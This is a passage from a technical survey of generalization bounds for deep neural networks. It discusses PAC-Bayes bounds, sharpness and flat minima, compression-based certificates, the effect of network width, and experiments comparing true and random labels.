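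The bounds are also five to six times the noisy networks' measured test error. Testing such a network on held-out images is a far better way to measure its performance, and gives an upper bound of about 3% on its error. The result is interesting because it uses only the training data and a property of the weights, so it explains part of the networks' success.

Minimizing the bound changes the weights, so the bound may no longer apply to the network that SGD found. Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 samples from the final noise distribution and found none as close to its centre as the original SGD solution, which therefore lies well inside the flat region. With random labels, minimizing the bound moved the weights a long way.

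### From the noisy network to the actual one

People use networks without adding noise to the weights. Letting σ shrink to zero does not extend the theorem to that case, because ‖w‖²/(2σ²) then grows without limit. A low average error over weights near w also doesn't rule out a high error at w itself.

*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) closes this gap with the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose that noise hardly ever changes the margin on a given input by more than γ/2. If the actual network misclassifies the input, its margin there is at most zero, so the noisy network's margin is nearly always at most γ/2. If every margin below γ/2 counts as an error of the noisy network, PAC-Bayes limits the rate of such errors on new examples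 by the rate on training examples. On the training examples, these errors nearly always occur where the actual network's margin is below γ. The actual network's test error is therefore at most the fraction of training examples with a margin below γ, plus a penalty.

This argument works only if noise is nearly harmless on new inputs as well as on training inputs. Assuming this would be partly circular, so Nagarajan and Kolter derive it one layer at a time. They require that, on the training data, each layer's outputs are not too large, none of its intermediate sums is too close to zero, and it doesn't strongly amplify changes in earlier layers. If these conditions hold for every layer up to a given one, noise hardly affects the same quantities in the next layer. PAC-Bayes then shows that the next layer's conditions also hold on most new inputs, and the same steps are repeated for the layer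 after it.

Repeating the step for each of D layers multiplies the penalty by D. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is

D × √( ‖w − w₀‖² / (σ*² × m) ),

where w₀ is the initial weights and σ* is the largest noise for which all the steps work. Earlier conversions required a typical draw of noise to be harmless on every possible input at once. Nagarajan and Kolter only require that, for each input, most draws are harmless, which permits more noise.

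In practice σ* is tiny and the bound is vacuous. A ReLU unit switches on or off when its intermediate sum crosses zero, and the proof requires that no unit switches on any training example. In a real network a few sums are always very close to zero, so very little noise is enough to switch a unit. Nagarajan and Kolter measured this effect in MNIST networks with 40 units per layer. The other quantities that limit σ* mostly had values between 1 and 100. The one that depends on the smallest sums was still about 10,000 after they dropped the worst 5% of the training examples. It fell to about 100 when they ignored half the units in each layer, but neither shortcut gives a valid bound. A proof that allowed a few units to switch might give a much tighter bound.

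Bazinet and colleagues avoid noise resilience altogether. They train a second, simpler network for which a good bound exists, and compare its predictions with those of the actual network on fresh unlabelled examples. The actual network can only be wrong where the second one is wrong or where the two disagree, so

actual network's error ≤ second network's error + rate of disagreement.

This works for any network, but the guarantee depends on the second network being simple and gives little information about whether the first lies in a flat region.

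### Compressed networks

If a code describes a network in b bits, a prior can give that network a probability of about 2^(−b). Then ln(1/P) is b × ln 2, and no noise is necessary. With the constants that Bazinet and colleagues use, the penalty is roughly

√( (b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

For 50,000 examples, a penalty of 0.1 limits the description to about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, while a penalty of 0.5 permits about 4.5 kilobytes. Flatness helps here, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued, because a network that tolerates large weight changes also tolerates coarse rounding.

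Rounding alone does not shorten the description enough. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues also restricted training to a random subspace with far fewer dimensions than the network has weights, so the description only needs to give a position in that subspace. Their bound on test error for MNIST was 11.6%. They argued that bounds this tight can explain generalization.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, dispute this. They computed the parts of these bounds separately for training sets of different sizes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. As the training set grew, the KL term barely changed, while the compressed network's training error was large and rose toward the test error. The bound is therefore close to the test error mainly because the compressed network already makes many mistakes on the training data. The original network, whose low test error needs explaining, makes almost none.

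The second finding is the stronger objection. Neyshabur and colleagues expected complexity to grow only slightly with the amount of correctly labelled data, so a flat KL term is not a fault in itself. But the term would also be flat if subspace size and the coarseness of the rounding largely determined the code length, whatever the network had learned. It would then reflect the compression method rather than the difficulty of the task.

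Compression has nevertheless produced such guarantees for language models. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes a model through self-generated training data instead of rounded weights. On a fixed dataset of two billion tokens (word fragments), larger models have both better bounds and lower test loss. The previous best bounds relied on rounding weights to 4 bits, and even an idealized version of that method is competitive only for small models trained for unusually long. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies models that have already been through a first stage of training. The earlier model serves as a fixed starting point, so the description needs to cover only the change in the weights.

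### The tightest certificates

Three developments have tightened the bounds for image classifiers since 2017. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained noisy networks to minimize the bound directly and fitted the prior on part of the data, which is valid if the bound uses only the rest. Bazinet and colleagues used a second network. In *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), Göring, Zhang and colleagues used the values in the network's last hidden layer and collected the earlier results. The table compares the best of these bounds with those for compressed networks. ResNets are widely used convolutional networks, and the number in each name is the network's depth.

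| Data | What the bound covers | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noisy fully connected network | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| MNIST | Compressed convolutional network | 1% | 11.6% |
| MNIST | Actual ResNet-18, through its last hidden layer | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Compressed convolutional network | not given | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Actual ResNet-18, through a second network | 5.8% | 17.4% |
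| CIFAR-10 | Actual ResNet-50, through its last hidden layer | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Compressed convolutional network | not given | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Actual ResNet-50, through its last hidden layer | 19.4% | 44.6% |

The rows cover different kinds of network, so they don't form a single ranking. Researchers also disagree about which bounds count as non-vacuous. For example, a 2025 bound by Than and Phan divides the space of inputs into regions. Göring and colleagues describe this bound as non-vacuous, while Bazinet and colleagues call it vacuous.

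The method that gives the lowest bounds for actual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 does not use sharpness. Göring and colleagues divide the training data into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one of the parts. For every left-out image, they find the training images whose last-hidden-layer values are most similar and predict the most common label among them. They add up three rates: how often this prediction is wrong, how often it differs from the extra network's prediction, and how often the extra network disagrees with the one trained on all the data. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, these rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and allowances for sampling error bring the total to 12.4%. Because the first two rates come from images that the extra network was not trained on, the method is closer to testing on held-out data than to a theory of flat minima.

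Bounds based on weight noise can still be very loose when the network was not trained to minimize them. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a classical bound of 946.8% for an MNIST network with 4.2 million weights and a test error of 0.82%. Its own bound, which uses distributions over data instead of weights, is 8.78%.

Göring and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to all the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy fell to 67%, but predictions based on the most similar images, as measured in the last hidden layer, were still 84% accurate. Much of the damage therefore occurs when the network converts the hidden layer into class scores, and a bound based on weight noise includes all of that damage. Göring and colleagues don't claim this proves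 that such bounds must be loose, and the 2.3% bound for noisy networks on MNIST shows that they can be tight.

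## Why does network size drop out, and does it come back?

The number of weights cancels out of the penalty for a network with Gaussian noise, which depends on ‖w‖²/(2σ²). But Dziugaite and Roy's bounds rose as their networks widened. σ is the amount of noise the network can tolerate, and a wide network may tolerate less.

### How the count cancels

The KL divergence is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over draws x of the noisy weights, where Q is the probability density of the noisy weights and P that of the prior. Take a single weight with trained value w and noise of standard deviation s, and a Gaussian prior with centre w₀ and standard deviation σ. Then

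ln(Q(x)/P(x)) = ln(σ/s) − (x − w)²/(2s²) + (x − w₀)²/(2σ²).

Under the noise, (x − w)² averages to s², and (x − w₀)² averages to s² + (w − w₀)². Substituting these averages gives

KL for one weight = (w − w₀)²/(2σ²) + ½(s²/σ² − 1 − ln(s²/σ²)).

If the noise on different weights is independent, the KL divergence of the whole network is the sum of these amounts. When s equals σ, the second part of each amount is zero, and the first parts add up to ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²). Two networks at the same distance from the prior's centre then have the same KL divergence, even if one has a thousand weights and the other a billion.

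When s and σ differ, each weight adds a positive amount to the KL divergence, so network size matters again. With s = 0.9σ, each weight adds about 0.0104, which totals about 17,100 for the small Inception network. On 50,000 examples, that alone makes the penalty about 0.41 in the form Bazinet and colleagues use. With s = σ/2, the added KL divergence is about 525,000 and the penalty exceeds 2.

So the prior needs the same spread as the noise, but nobody knows before training how much noise the network will tolerate. A grid of candidate priors, like Dziugaite and Roy's, solves this while adding little to the KL divergence. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) describes a search over fewer than 20,000 values of σ, which adds at most ln 20,000, or about 9.9, regardless of the network's size.

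### Weights that cost nothing

A weight that may take any value in its agreed range takes zero bits to describe. Likewise, a weight adds nothing to the KL divergence if its noisy distribution is the same as the prior.

For example, some pixels at the edges of MNIST images are black in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is multiplied by zero, so its gradient is zero and SGD without weight decay leaves it at its initial value w₀. Noise on this weight does not affect the training loss. If the prior is centred at the initial weights, the weight adds nothing to the KL divergence, and neither would a million more like it. If the prior is centred at zero, each one adds w₀²/(2σ²).

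In most cases, a combination of weights is idle rather than a single weight. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, prove that a linear model with k weights and n examples, where n is less than k, has k − n perpendicular directions in which the weights can move without changing any training prediction. They also trained a small network with 2,181 weights to classify 1,000 points in the plane. Moving the weights a distance of about 10, half their norm, within the 500 flattest directions left every point's predicted class unchanged, while moving them only 0.1 in the three sharpest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

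Maddox and colleagues count the directions that do matter with a quantity called effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and z is a positive constant. A direction with curvature much larger than z counts as almost 1, and one with curvature much smaller than z as almost 0. In Bayesian linear regression, each term is the fraction by which the data reduce the prior variance in that direction, or 1 − s²/σ² in the notation above. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes the sum as the number of parameters that the data determine.

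Some of this flatness comes from the architecture. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) shows that the rank of the Hessian, its number of nonzero eigenvalues, grows in proportion to layer width, while the number of weights grows with the square of that width. A wide network therefore has a large proportion of flat directions even before training, so their presence does not show that training found a simple solution.

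When all the weights get equal noise, the sharp directions limit σ, even though the idle directions could take more noise. Dziugaite and Roy let the noise vary from weight to weight, which may be why a sevenfold increase in the number of weights raised their KL divergence by only about half.

### Noise in a wide layer

Suppose a layer has h inputs and h outputs, and we add independent noise of standard deviation σ to each of its h² weights. For an input vector x, the change in each output is a sum of h noise terms, each multiplied by one entry of x, so it has standard deviation σ‖x‖. The vector of all h output changes therefore has length about σ√h‖x‖.

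With σ = 0.01, the change is 0.1‖x‖ for 100 units but ‖x‖ for 10,000 units, as large as the input. Bringing it back to 0.1‖x‖ requires reducing σ to 0.001, which makes ‖w‖²/(2σ²) a hundred times as large for the same ‖w‖. In general, keeping the relative change fixed requires σ to shrink like 1/√h, so for a fixed norm the KL divergence grows like h.

This argument is pessimistic if later layers amplify the noise less than they amplify the signal. This can happen because the noise points in random directions, while training can align the layers with the directions that carry useful information. A proof that has to cover every possible input can't easily use this difference.

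### The spectrally normalized margin bound

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) gives a bound that contains the factor h explicitly and covers the actual network instead of the noisy one. The network has D layers of at most h units each, and its inputs have length at most B. For layer i, let Sᵢ be the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and let Fᵢ be the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

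The proof begins by limiting how far noise can move the outputs. If the noise matrix in layer i has spectral norm Uᵢ, and Uᵢ is at most Sᵢ/D, then the output changes by at most

e × B × (S₁ × … × S_D) × (U₁/S₁ + … + U_D/S_D),

where e is about 2.72. Next, a result about random matrices shows that, with probability at least one half, every Uᵢ is at most σ√(2h ln(4Dh)). The proof chooses σ small enough that the output then changes by at most a quarter of the margin γ on every possible input. This makes σ proportional to 1/√h, apart from a logarithm, and substituting it into ‖w‖²/(2σ²) brings in the factor h. The actual network's test error is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus a penalty of roughly

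√( B² D² h × (S₁² × … × S_D²) × (F₁²/S₁² + … + F_D²/S_D²) / (γ² m) ).

According to *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026), which restates this bound, the product of spectral norms measures how sensitive the outputs are to the inputs. This product grows exponentially with depth unless the spectral norms are close to 1.

This bound can be worse than one based on counting weights, since the VC dimension gives a penalty of about √(D²h²/m). If, favourably, B² × S₁² × … × S_D² / γ² is about 1 and every layer has the same ratio r = F²/S², the new penalty is about √(D³hr/m), which is smaller only if r is below h/D. The ratio r lies between 1, for a matrix that acts in a single direction, and h, for one that stretches all directions equally. With ten layers of 1,000 units, r has to be below 100, so the new bound is worse than counting weights when the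 layers stretch all directions equally and r is 1,000.

Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved a similar bound by a different method, and the revised version of their bound is strictly tighter. It has no explicit factor h, but it sums the lengths of the units' weight vectors instead of the squared lengths. If all h units have vectors of similar length, this sum is about √h times F, and squaring it brings back the factor h.

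### What keeps sharpness low

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, by Neyshabur and colleagues, also gives three conditions that guarantee low expected sharpness in a trained network (Theorem 1). These conditions take into account which ReLU units are switched on for a given input.

Successive layers must not cancel each other. If one layer's output lies mostly in directions that the next layer maps to nearly zero, the resulting output is small compared with the weights, and noise can easily exceed it. The condition compares the size of a product of weight matrices with the sizes of its factors, using a constant μ that is about 1 for randomly oriented matrices and close to 0 for layers that nearly cancel.

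The theorem also requires that few units have intermediate sums close to zero, so that a little noise switches only a few on or off. At most a fraction C₂ × t of the units in a layer may have a sum within t of zero. This condition is milder than Nagarajan and Kolter's later requirement that no unit switches at all. The remaining condition uses a constant C₃ to limit how large a unit's incoming weights can be relative to what is typical for its layer, because a unit with much larger weights could change the output greatly if noise switched it on.

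In a ten-layer network trained on MNIST, with 1,000 units per layer and over 10 million weights, Neyshabur and colleagues found that μ was at least 1/4, C₂ at most 5 and C₃ at most 3. The conditions therefore seem realistic, at least for that network.

Let ρᵢ be the standard deviation of the noise in layer i, divided by μ² times the layer's root-mean-square weight. The upper bound on expected sharpness contains the term (1 + ρ₁) × … × (1 + ρ_D) − 1, where D is the number of layers. At a fixed noise level, this term grows exponentially with depth. But if the noise in each layer is proportional to 1/D, the term stays bounded. For example, (1 + 0.1/D)^D is below 1.106 for every D. An older bound, based on the norm Fᵢ of each layer's weights, has a capacity proportional to 4F₁² × … × 4F_D². With ten layers, the factors of 4 alone multiply to about a million.

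With the noise divided in this way, the limit on sharpness is roughly proportional to an overall noise level σ, and the penalty is approximately

√( (D²/μ⁴) × (h₁h₀ + h₂h₁ + … + h_Dh_{D−1}) / (σ²m) ),

where hᵢ is the number of units in layer i and h₀ is the number of inputs. Layer i has hᵢ × hᵢ₋₁ weights, so the sum in the middle is the number of weights in the network. It comes back because the noise in each layer is now proportional to the layer's typical weight. Each weight then contributes, on average, a fixed amount to the sum of wᵢ²/σᵢ², so the norms cancel and only the count remains.

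This makes the theorem useless as a guarantee for large networks. With 10 million weights, ten layers, μ = 1/4, σ = 1 and MNIST's 60,000 training images, the penalty is about 2,000. The VC dimension is roughly D times the number of weights. The corresponding quantity in the theorem is D²/(μ⁴σ²) times the number of weights, which is larger for any σ up to 1. The theorem is valuable because it helps explain what makes a deep network tolerant of noise.

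### The width test on MNIST

Neyshabur and colleagues also tested whether sharpness and the KL divergence together can explain why MNIST networks keep improving as they grow beyond the 32 hidden units needed to fit the training data. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, varying only the number of hidden units. They trained each network using SGD with batches of 64 until its cross-entropy was below 0.0001.

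To measure expected sharpness, they gave each weight w noise with standard deviation α(10|w| + 1) and averaged over 1,000 draws. They repeated this for several values of α and plotted sharpness against the KL divergence. A network with a lower curve has a smaller KL divergence at the same sharpness, so it is simpler by the joint measure.

The curves fell as the networks widened, but only up to 128 units. Beyond that, test error kept improving but the joint measure did not. The norm of the weights, divided by the margin, also began to rise after 128 units, and the spectral norm increased somewhat after 512. One norm, which adds up squared products of weights along all paths from input to output, continued to fall. But the capacity bound based on it also includes the number of hidden units as a factor, so the bound doesn't track the improvement in test error either.

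Strictly speaking, the joint measure is not a bound here. The formula for its KL divergence assumes that, for each weight, the prior has the same spread as the noise, but that spread depends on the trained weight. With a valid prior, the spreads would generally differ and each weight would add to the KL divergence, as in the calculation above.

### Later tests of width

Part of the problem is that the norm is measured from zero. ReLU networks are commonly initialized with weights of variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. A layer with h units then has a squared norm of about 2h before training, so a prior centred at zero penalizes width whatever the network learns.

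*Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, 2018) confirmed this with networks of up to 32,768 hidden units. On CIFAR-10, the norm of the hidden layer's weights eventually rose with width, but their distance from initialization fell. The trained weights were almost perpendicular to the initial ones in small networks but pointed in nearly the same direction in large ones. A wide random layer already contains many useful features, so training has less to change.

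The spectrally normalized bound uses the distance from initialization, but it still rose in wide networks because its factor of √h grew faster than the distance shrank. All the earlier norm-based bounds in the comparison fell at first and then rose significantly as the network widened. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues proved a new bound for networks with one hidden layer that kept falling. For each hidden unit, they multiply the distance its incoming weights moved in training by the norm of its outgoing weights, then add up the products. Both quantities shrank faster than 1/√h, so the sum over h units fell. This bound decreases with width without using sharpness, but its values are still far too large to guarantee anything.

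Maddox and colleagues tested sharpness itself on CIFAR-100, using 1/σ², the measure based on the largest noise that a network tolerates. The table gives correlations with test error among networks with a training loss below 0.1. A useful measure should have a high positive correlation.

| Measure | ResNet-18s of different widths | Convolutional networks of different widths and depths |
|---|---|---|
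| 1/σ², equal noise on all weights | −0.74 | −0.79 |
| 1/σ², noise scaled to each weight's magnitude | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Effective dimensionality of the Hessian | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Logarithm of a norm over paths | 0.98 | 0.94 |

When the noise has the same σ in every network, the measure ranks the networks in the wrong direction. Maddox and colleagues explain that noise with a fixed σ has a greater total length in a larger network, so σ has to shrink as the network grows. Scaling the noise to each weight's magnitude largely corrects the ranking.

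Effective dimensionality falls with width because it counts sharp directions instead of adding up their curvatures. A wide network can have fewer sharp directions and still tolerate less noise applied equally to all weights, if those few directions are very sharp. But the correlation may also reflect how closely the networks fit their data. The Hessian of the cross-entropy vanishes as the loss approaches zero, and a loss limit of 0.1 still allows wider networks to have lower losses.

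The effect of width is also hard to capture with bounds that don't use weight noise. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, argue that a good theory should reproduce how weakly test error depends on the number of weights. Their own bound uses the prior probability of the functions a network can compute. It is non-vacuous and tracks many differences between architectures, but they acknowledge that it does not capture the effect of width.

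*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) has more success with bounds that tighten when the trained weight matrices act in only a few directions. These bounds grow between widths of 100 and 300, as a weight count would, but stay roughly constant between 300 and 700, as test error does.

In the most recent test, *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) combined flatness with a guarantee for the actual network. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, using a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU. Their KL divergence does not include the number of weights, but their limit on the difference between the noisy and the actual network's loss includes the number of hidden units. They fitted a power of the width to each quantity. The table shows how each quantity would change under these fits if the width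 doubled, at two training step sizes.

| Quantity | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | −3% | −7% |
| Bound based on smoothness and flatness | +21% | +30% |
| Earlier bound based on margins | +69% | +37% |

With the true number of training examples, all these bounds are vacuous, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues computed them as if there were 100 billion examples. In a separate calculation with σ fixed, the term containing the flatness measures grew by about 17% per doubling of the width. Without the norm of the weights, which multiplies those measures, the term grew by only about 8%.

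## Why does sharpness fail to separate true labels from random ones?

Worst-case sharpness is sometimes lower for a network trained on random labels than for one trained on true labels, even though the first can only guess on new images and the second classifies most of them correctly. Sharpness also has trouble ranking networks of different widths, but that should be a harder test, because two wide networks may differ in test error by less than a percentage point.

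### True labels against random labels

Neyshabur and colleagues ran this test in 2017 on CIFAR-10 with a version of VGG, a widely used convolutional network. Their version had eight convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 512 units, and an output layer for the class scores. They trained it on subsets of the training images, with either true or random labels, until the cross-entropy fell below 0.0001. Every network fitted its training labels without error.

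They then let each weight w change by up to 0.0005 × (|w| + 1), the smaller of the two ranges Keskar and colleagues had used, and searched for the combination of changes that raised the loss most. The search ran for 2,000 steps of gradient ascent, much longer than Keskar's, with each step computed on 64 examples.

With large training sets, the network trained on random labels was sharper than the one trained on true labels, as it should be, but with small training sets it was flatter. Neyshabur and colleagues place these reversals among "networks of smaller size", but all the networks in this experiment had the same architecture, and the horizontal axis of their figure is the size of the training set, from 10,000 to 50,000 images.

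Worst-case sharpness alone cannot give a useful guarantee if even one network trained on true labels is sharper than a network trained on random labels. The random-label network has an expected test error of 90%, so a valid bound must allow at least 90% at its level of sharpness. If the bound increases with sharpness, it must also allow at least 90% for the sharper true-label network, however low that network's real error is.

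The failure is only partial, though. As the training set grows, the random-label network goes from flatter than the true-label network to sharper. This agrees with the expectation that memorizing more random labels adds more complexity than fitting more true ones. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (2018) also found the expected order on CIFAR-10. It plots the training loss around three solutions found by SGD, and the flat region around each one is larger with true labels than with random ones.

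Measures based on the size of the weights separated true labels from random ones better than sharpness did in the 2017 experiment. Neyshabur and colleagues computed four of these measures. One used the product of the layers' norms, and another, a path norm, used products of weights along paths from input to output. They divided each measure by the square of the margin, using the margin that 5% of the training images fall below because the smallest margin depends on a few unusual images. All four measures were higher for random labels at every training-set size, and the difference grew with the size of the set. They did not adjust sharpness for the margin, which may be one reason it did worse.

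### Adding random labels to a fixed training set

Networks trained on true and random labels solve different problems, so their sharpness may not be comparable. Neyshabur and colleagues avoided this objection in another experiment. They trained networks to fit both a training set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with true labels and a "confusion set" of up to 5,000 more images with random labels.

Every resulting network classifies the same 10,000 true examples perfectly, so they all solve the same training problem, but their test error increases with the size of the confusion set. The experiment is therefore a version of the ranking test in which networks that generalize poorly are produced on purpose.

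The norms rose along with the test error, but sharpness again tracked it poorly. This is a serious failure for a complexity measure, because the weights must hold about 16,600 bits to fit 5,000 random labels.

Ordinary training doesn't include a confusion set, though, and a measure might do better or worse on solutions that differ only because of batch size or step size.

### Curvature fades as margins grow

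A likely cause of this failure is that the curvature of the cross-entropy vanishes as the loss approaches zero, an effect Chen and colleagues described. With two classes, the cross-entropy on one example is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the margin. The network gives the correct class the probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−M)), and the second derivative of the loss with respect to M is q(1 − q).

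| Margin M | Probability of correct class, q | Loss | Curvature factor, q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

To get the curvature with respect to the weights, we differentiate through the margin:

Hessian for one example = q(1 − q) ∇M ∇Mᵀ − (1 − q) ∇²M.

Here ∇M lists the derivatives of the margin with respect to each weight, so it measures how sensitive the network's prediction is. The factors q(1 − q) and 1 − q depend only on how confident the network is, and both are always smaller than the loss on that example. If the average training loss is below 0.0001, the average of each factor is below 0.0001 too, whether the labels are true or random. (With ten classes, the corresponding limit is twice the loss.)

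The Hessian of a fully fitted network can therefore be tiny even when ∇M is large. Using the same stopping limit for every network does not fully correct for this. Two networks that both stopped below 0.0001 might have ended at 0.00009 and 0.00003, and that difference alone would make the confidence factors about three times as large in the first as in the second.

Growing confidence lowers the curvature without changing any predictions. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin, so an example with a margin of 5 now has a margin of 10. For that example, q(1 − q) shrinks by a factor of about 146, while the squared length of ∇M grows by a factor of at most 4. The first term of the Hessian therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 36.

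Neyshabur and colleagues make a similar point about norms, and their reasoning also applies to sharpness. Once a network fits all its labels, cross-entropy can only approach zero if the scores grow without limit, which requires the weights to grow too. The final norm then mostly reflects how long the network was trained, so Neyshabur and colleagues adjusted norms for the margin.

Zhang and Louis observed this kind of drift in ResNet-50s that they kept training on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, after the networks had reached 100% training accuracy. The norm of the weights continued to grow with Adam but stayed nearly level under SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Test error changed little in either case.

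### Equal losses can hide different solutions

Stopping all networks at the same loss removes only part of the problem, because two networks can reach the same loss in different ways. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) treats a network's margin as the norm of its weights multiplied by its normalized margin, which is the margin it would have if its weights were rescaled to a standard size. With true labels, training reaches a low loss by separating the classes well, which gives a large normalized margin. With random labels, the normalized margin is much smaller, so the network can reach a low loss only by increasing the norm.

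The probability q depends on the product of these two factors, so the confidence factors in the Hessian don't distinguish between the two solutions. The ratio of the norm to the margin does distinguish them, because the norm cancels and leaves the inverse of the normalized margin. This is consistent with the 2017 experiments, where norms gave better results than sharpness.

Neyshabur and colleagues measured worst-case sharpness at a finite distance from the trained weights, where the Hessian may approximate the loss poorly. The scale of the scores still affects sharpness at that distance, but larger scores can either increase or decrease it. The table shows how much the logistic loss rises when a perturbation lowers an example's margin by 50% or 150%, both for an original margin of 5 and for the same network with all its scores doubled.

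| Drop in margin | Rise in loss, original scores | Rise in loss, doubled scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (prediction stays correct) | 0.072 | 0.007 |
| 150% (prediction becomes wrong) | 2.57 | 5.01 |

Doubling the scores doesn't change the network's predictions, but it makes the network look about eleven times flatter at one perturbation size and almost twice as sharp at the other. A ranking by sharpness can therefore change with the perturbation size, even if generalization has not changed.

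The limit on how far each weight can move may also favour networks with large weights. This limit is about 0.0005, which is 1% of a weight of 0.05 but only 0.5% of a weight of 0.1. If a network fits random labels by using larger weights, the perturbations are smaller relative to those weights, and the network may look flatter than it should. Neyshabur and colleagues also point to the scale of the weights as a weakness of the measure.

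The search for the worst perturbation could add errors, because it starts where the gradient is almost zero and may make little progress in some networks.

All these effects make the ranking unreliable, but none explains why the order should depend on the size of the training set. Explaining that would require measuring the margins, the norms and the sensitivity ∇M separately at each size.

### Sharpness plotted against KL divergence

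In response, Neyshabur and colleagues stopped using sharpness on its own. They compared true and random labels again by plotting expected sharpness against KL divergence, as they also did for the width test.

With the same noise as in that test, of standard deviation α(10|w| + 1) on each weight w, they computed the KL divergence as

KL = (1/α²) × Σ (w / (10|w| + 1))²,

where the sum runs over all the weights. Varying α traces a curve for each network, and a lower curve again means a simpler network.

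Neyshabur and colleagues plotted KL divergence against expected sharpness for training sets of 5,000 to 50,000 images. The curves were clearly lower for true labels than for random ones. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, the networks trained on random labels had a higher KL divergence. The curves also rose much more with the size of the training set when the labels were random. The joint measure therefore passed both parts of the random-label test.

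It also did better in the confusion set experiment. At a fixed expected sharpness, networks with higher test error had a higher KL divergence.

These results concern only the ranking of networks. The KL divergences in the plots for true and random labels reach about 300 million. Even a divergence of 100 million, with 50,000 training examples, gives a penalty of about 179 in Neyshabur's form of the bound, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

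It is also unclear how much sharpness contributes to the joint measure's success. The KL divergence is a kind of norm, and norms adjusted for the margin had already separated true from random labels. Fixing the expected sharpness may mainly put the networks on a common scale, as dividing by the margin does. Comparing networks with equal norms and margins would show whether sharpness adds anything.

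### Normalized sharpness

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, changed both the measure and the loss. Their normalized sharpness combines curvature with the size of the weights, so it doesn't change when one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink to compensate. They also removed the effect of confidence by dividing each image's class scores by their standard deviation before computing the cross-entropy, so multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the loss.

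This division keeps the curvature from shrinking toward zero. With ten classes, the largest possible margin after the division is 10/3, which occurs when the nine incorrect classes all have the same low score. The probability of the correct class is then about 0.76, and q(1 − q) is about 0.18. In the ordinary logistic loss, q(1 − q) is 0.000045 at a margin of 10.

Tsuzuku and his co-authors tested the measure on four combinations of network and data:

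- a fully connected network with three hidden layers on MNIST
- LeNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST
- LeNet on CIFAR-10
- a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, on CIFAR-10

They trained each combination 100 times with Adam, without regularization or altered images. For each run they chose the proportion of random labels at random, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Training accuracy was close to 100% even with random labels, so differences in the generalization gap came almost entirely from differences in test accuracy.

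In all four cases, networks that had fitted more random labels tended to have higher normalized sharpness. For the Wide ResNets, normalized sharpness had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalization gap, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary trace of the Hessian. Tsuzuku and colleagues conclude that the ordinary trace can no longer distinguish the models in larger networks with normalization layers, which standardize the values inside the network. That conclusion seems too strong given a correlation of 0.71, but normalized sharpness is a substantial improvement.

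The comparison does not show which change caused the improvement, because Tsuzuku and colleagues computed the trace with the usual cross-entropy but computed normalized sharpness with the rescaled scores. The improvement may have come from accounting for the size of the weights, from removing the effect of confidence, or from both. Separating these effects would require computing the ordinary trace with the rescaled scores as well.

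The test is also fairly easy, because the proportion of random labels varied from none to all, which on CIFAR-10 gives a very wide range of generalization gaps. A measure could correlate well with the gap over that range and still fail to correctly rank networks trained on the same labels.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports a similar result for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Two sharpness measures increased strongly as the proportion of random labels rose in steps of 20%. The first, the Fisher-Rao norm, multiplies each squared weight by the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to that weight and sums the products. The second, relative flatness, also combines the size of the weights with the curvature of the loss. The paper attributes the increase to the network having to learn a more complex function.

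This explanation is plausible, but neither measure controls for confidence. Zhang and colleagues found in 2016 that random labels take longer to fit. If the networks with noisier labels ended at a higher training loss, both measures would rise for that reason too.

### Labels, datasets and optimizers

Zhang and Louis found that a measure combining the norm with tolerance to noise can fail even when its noise level doesn't depend on cross-entropy. For m training examples, the measure is

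√( (‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(m/δ) + 10) / m ),

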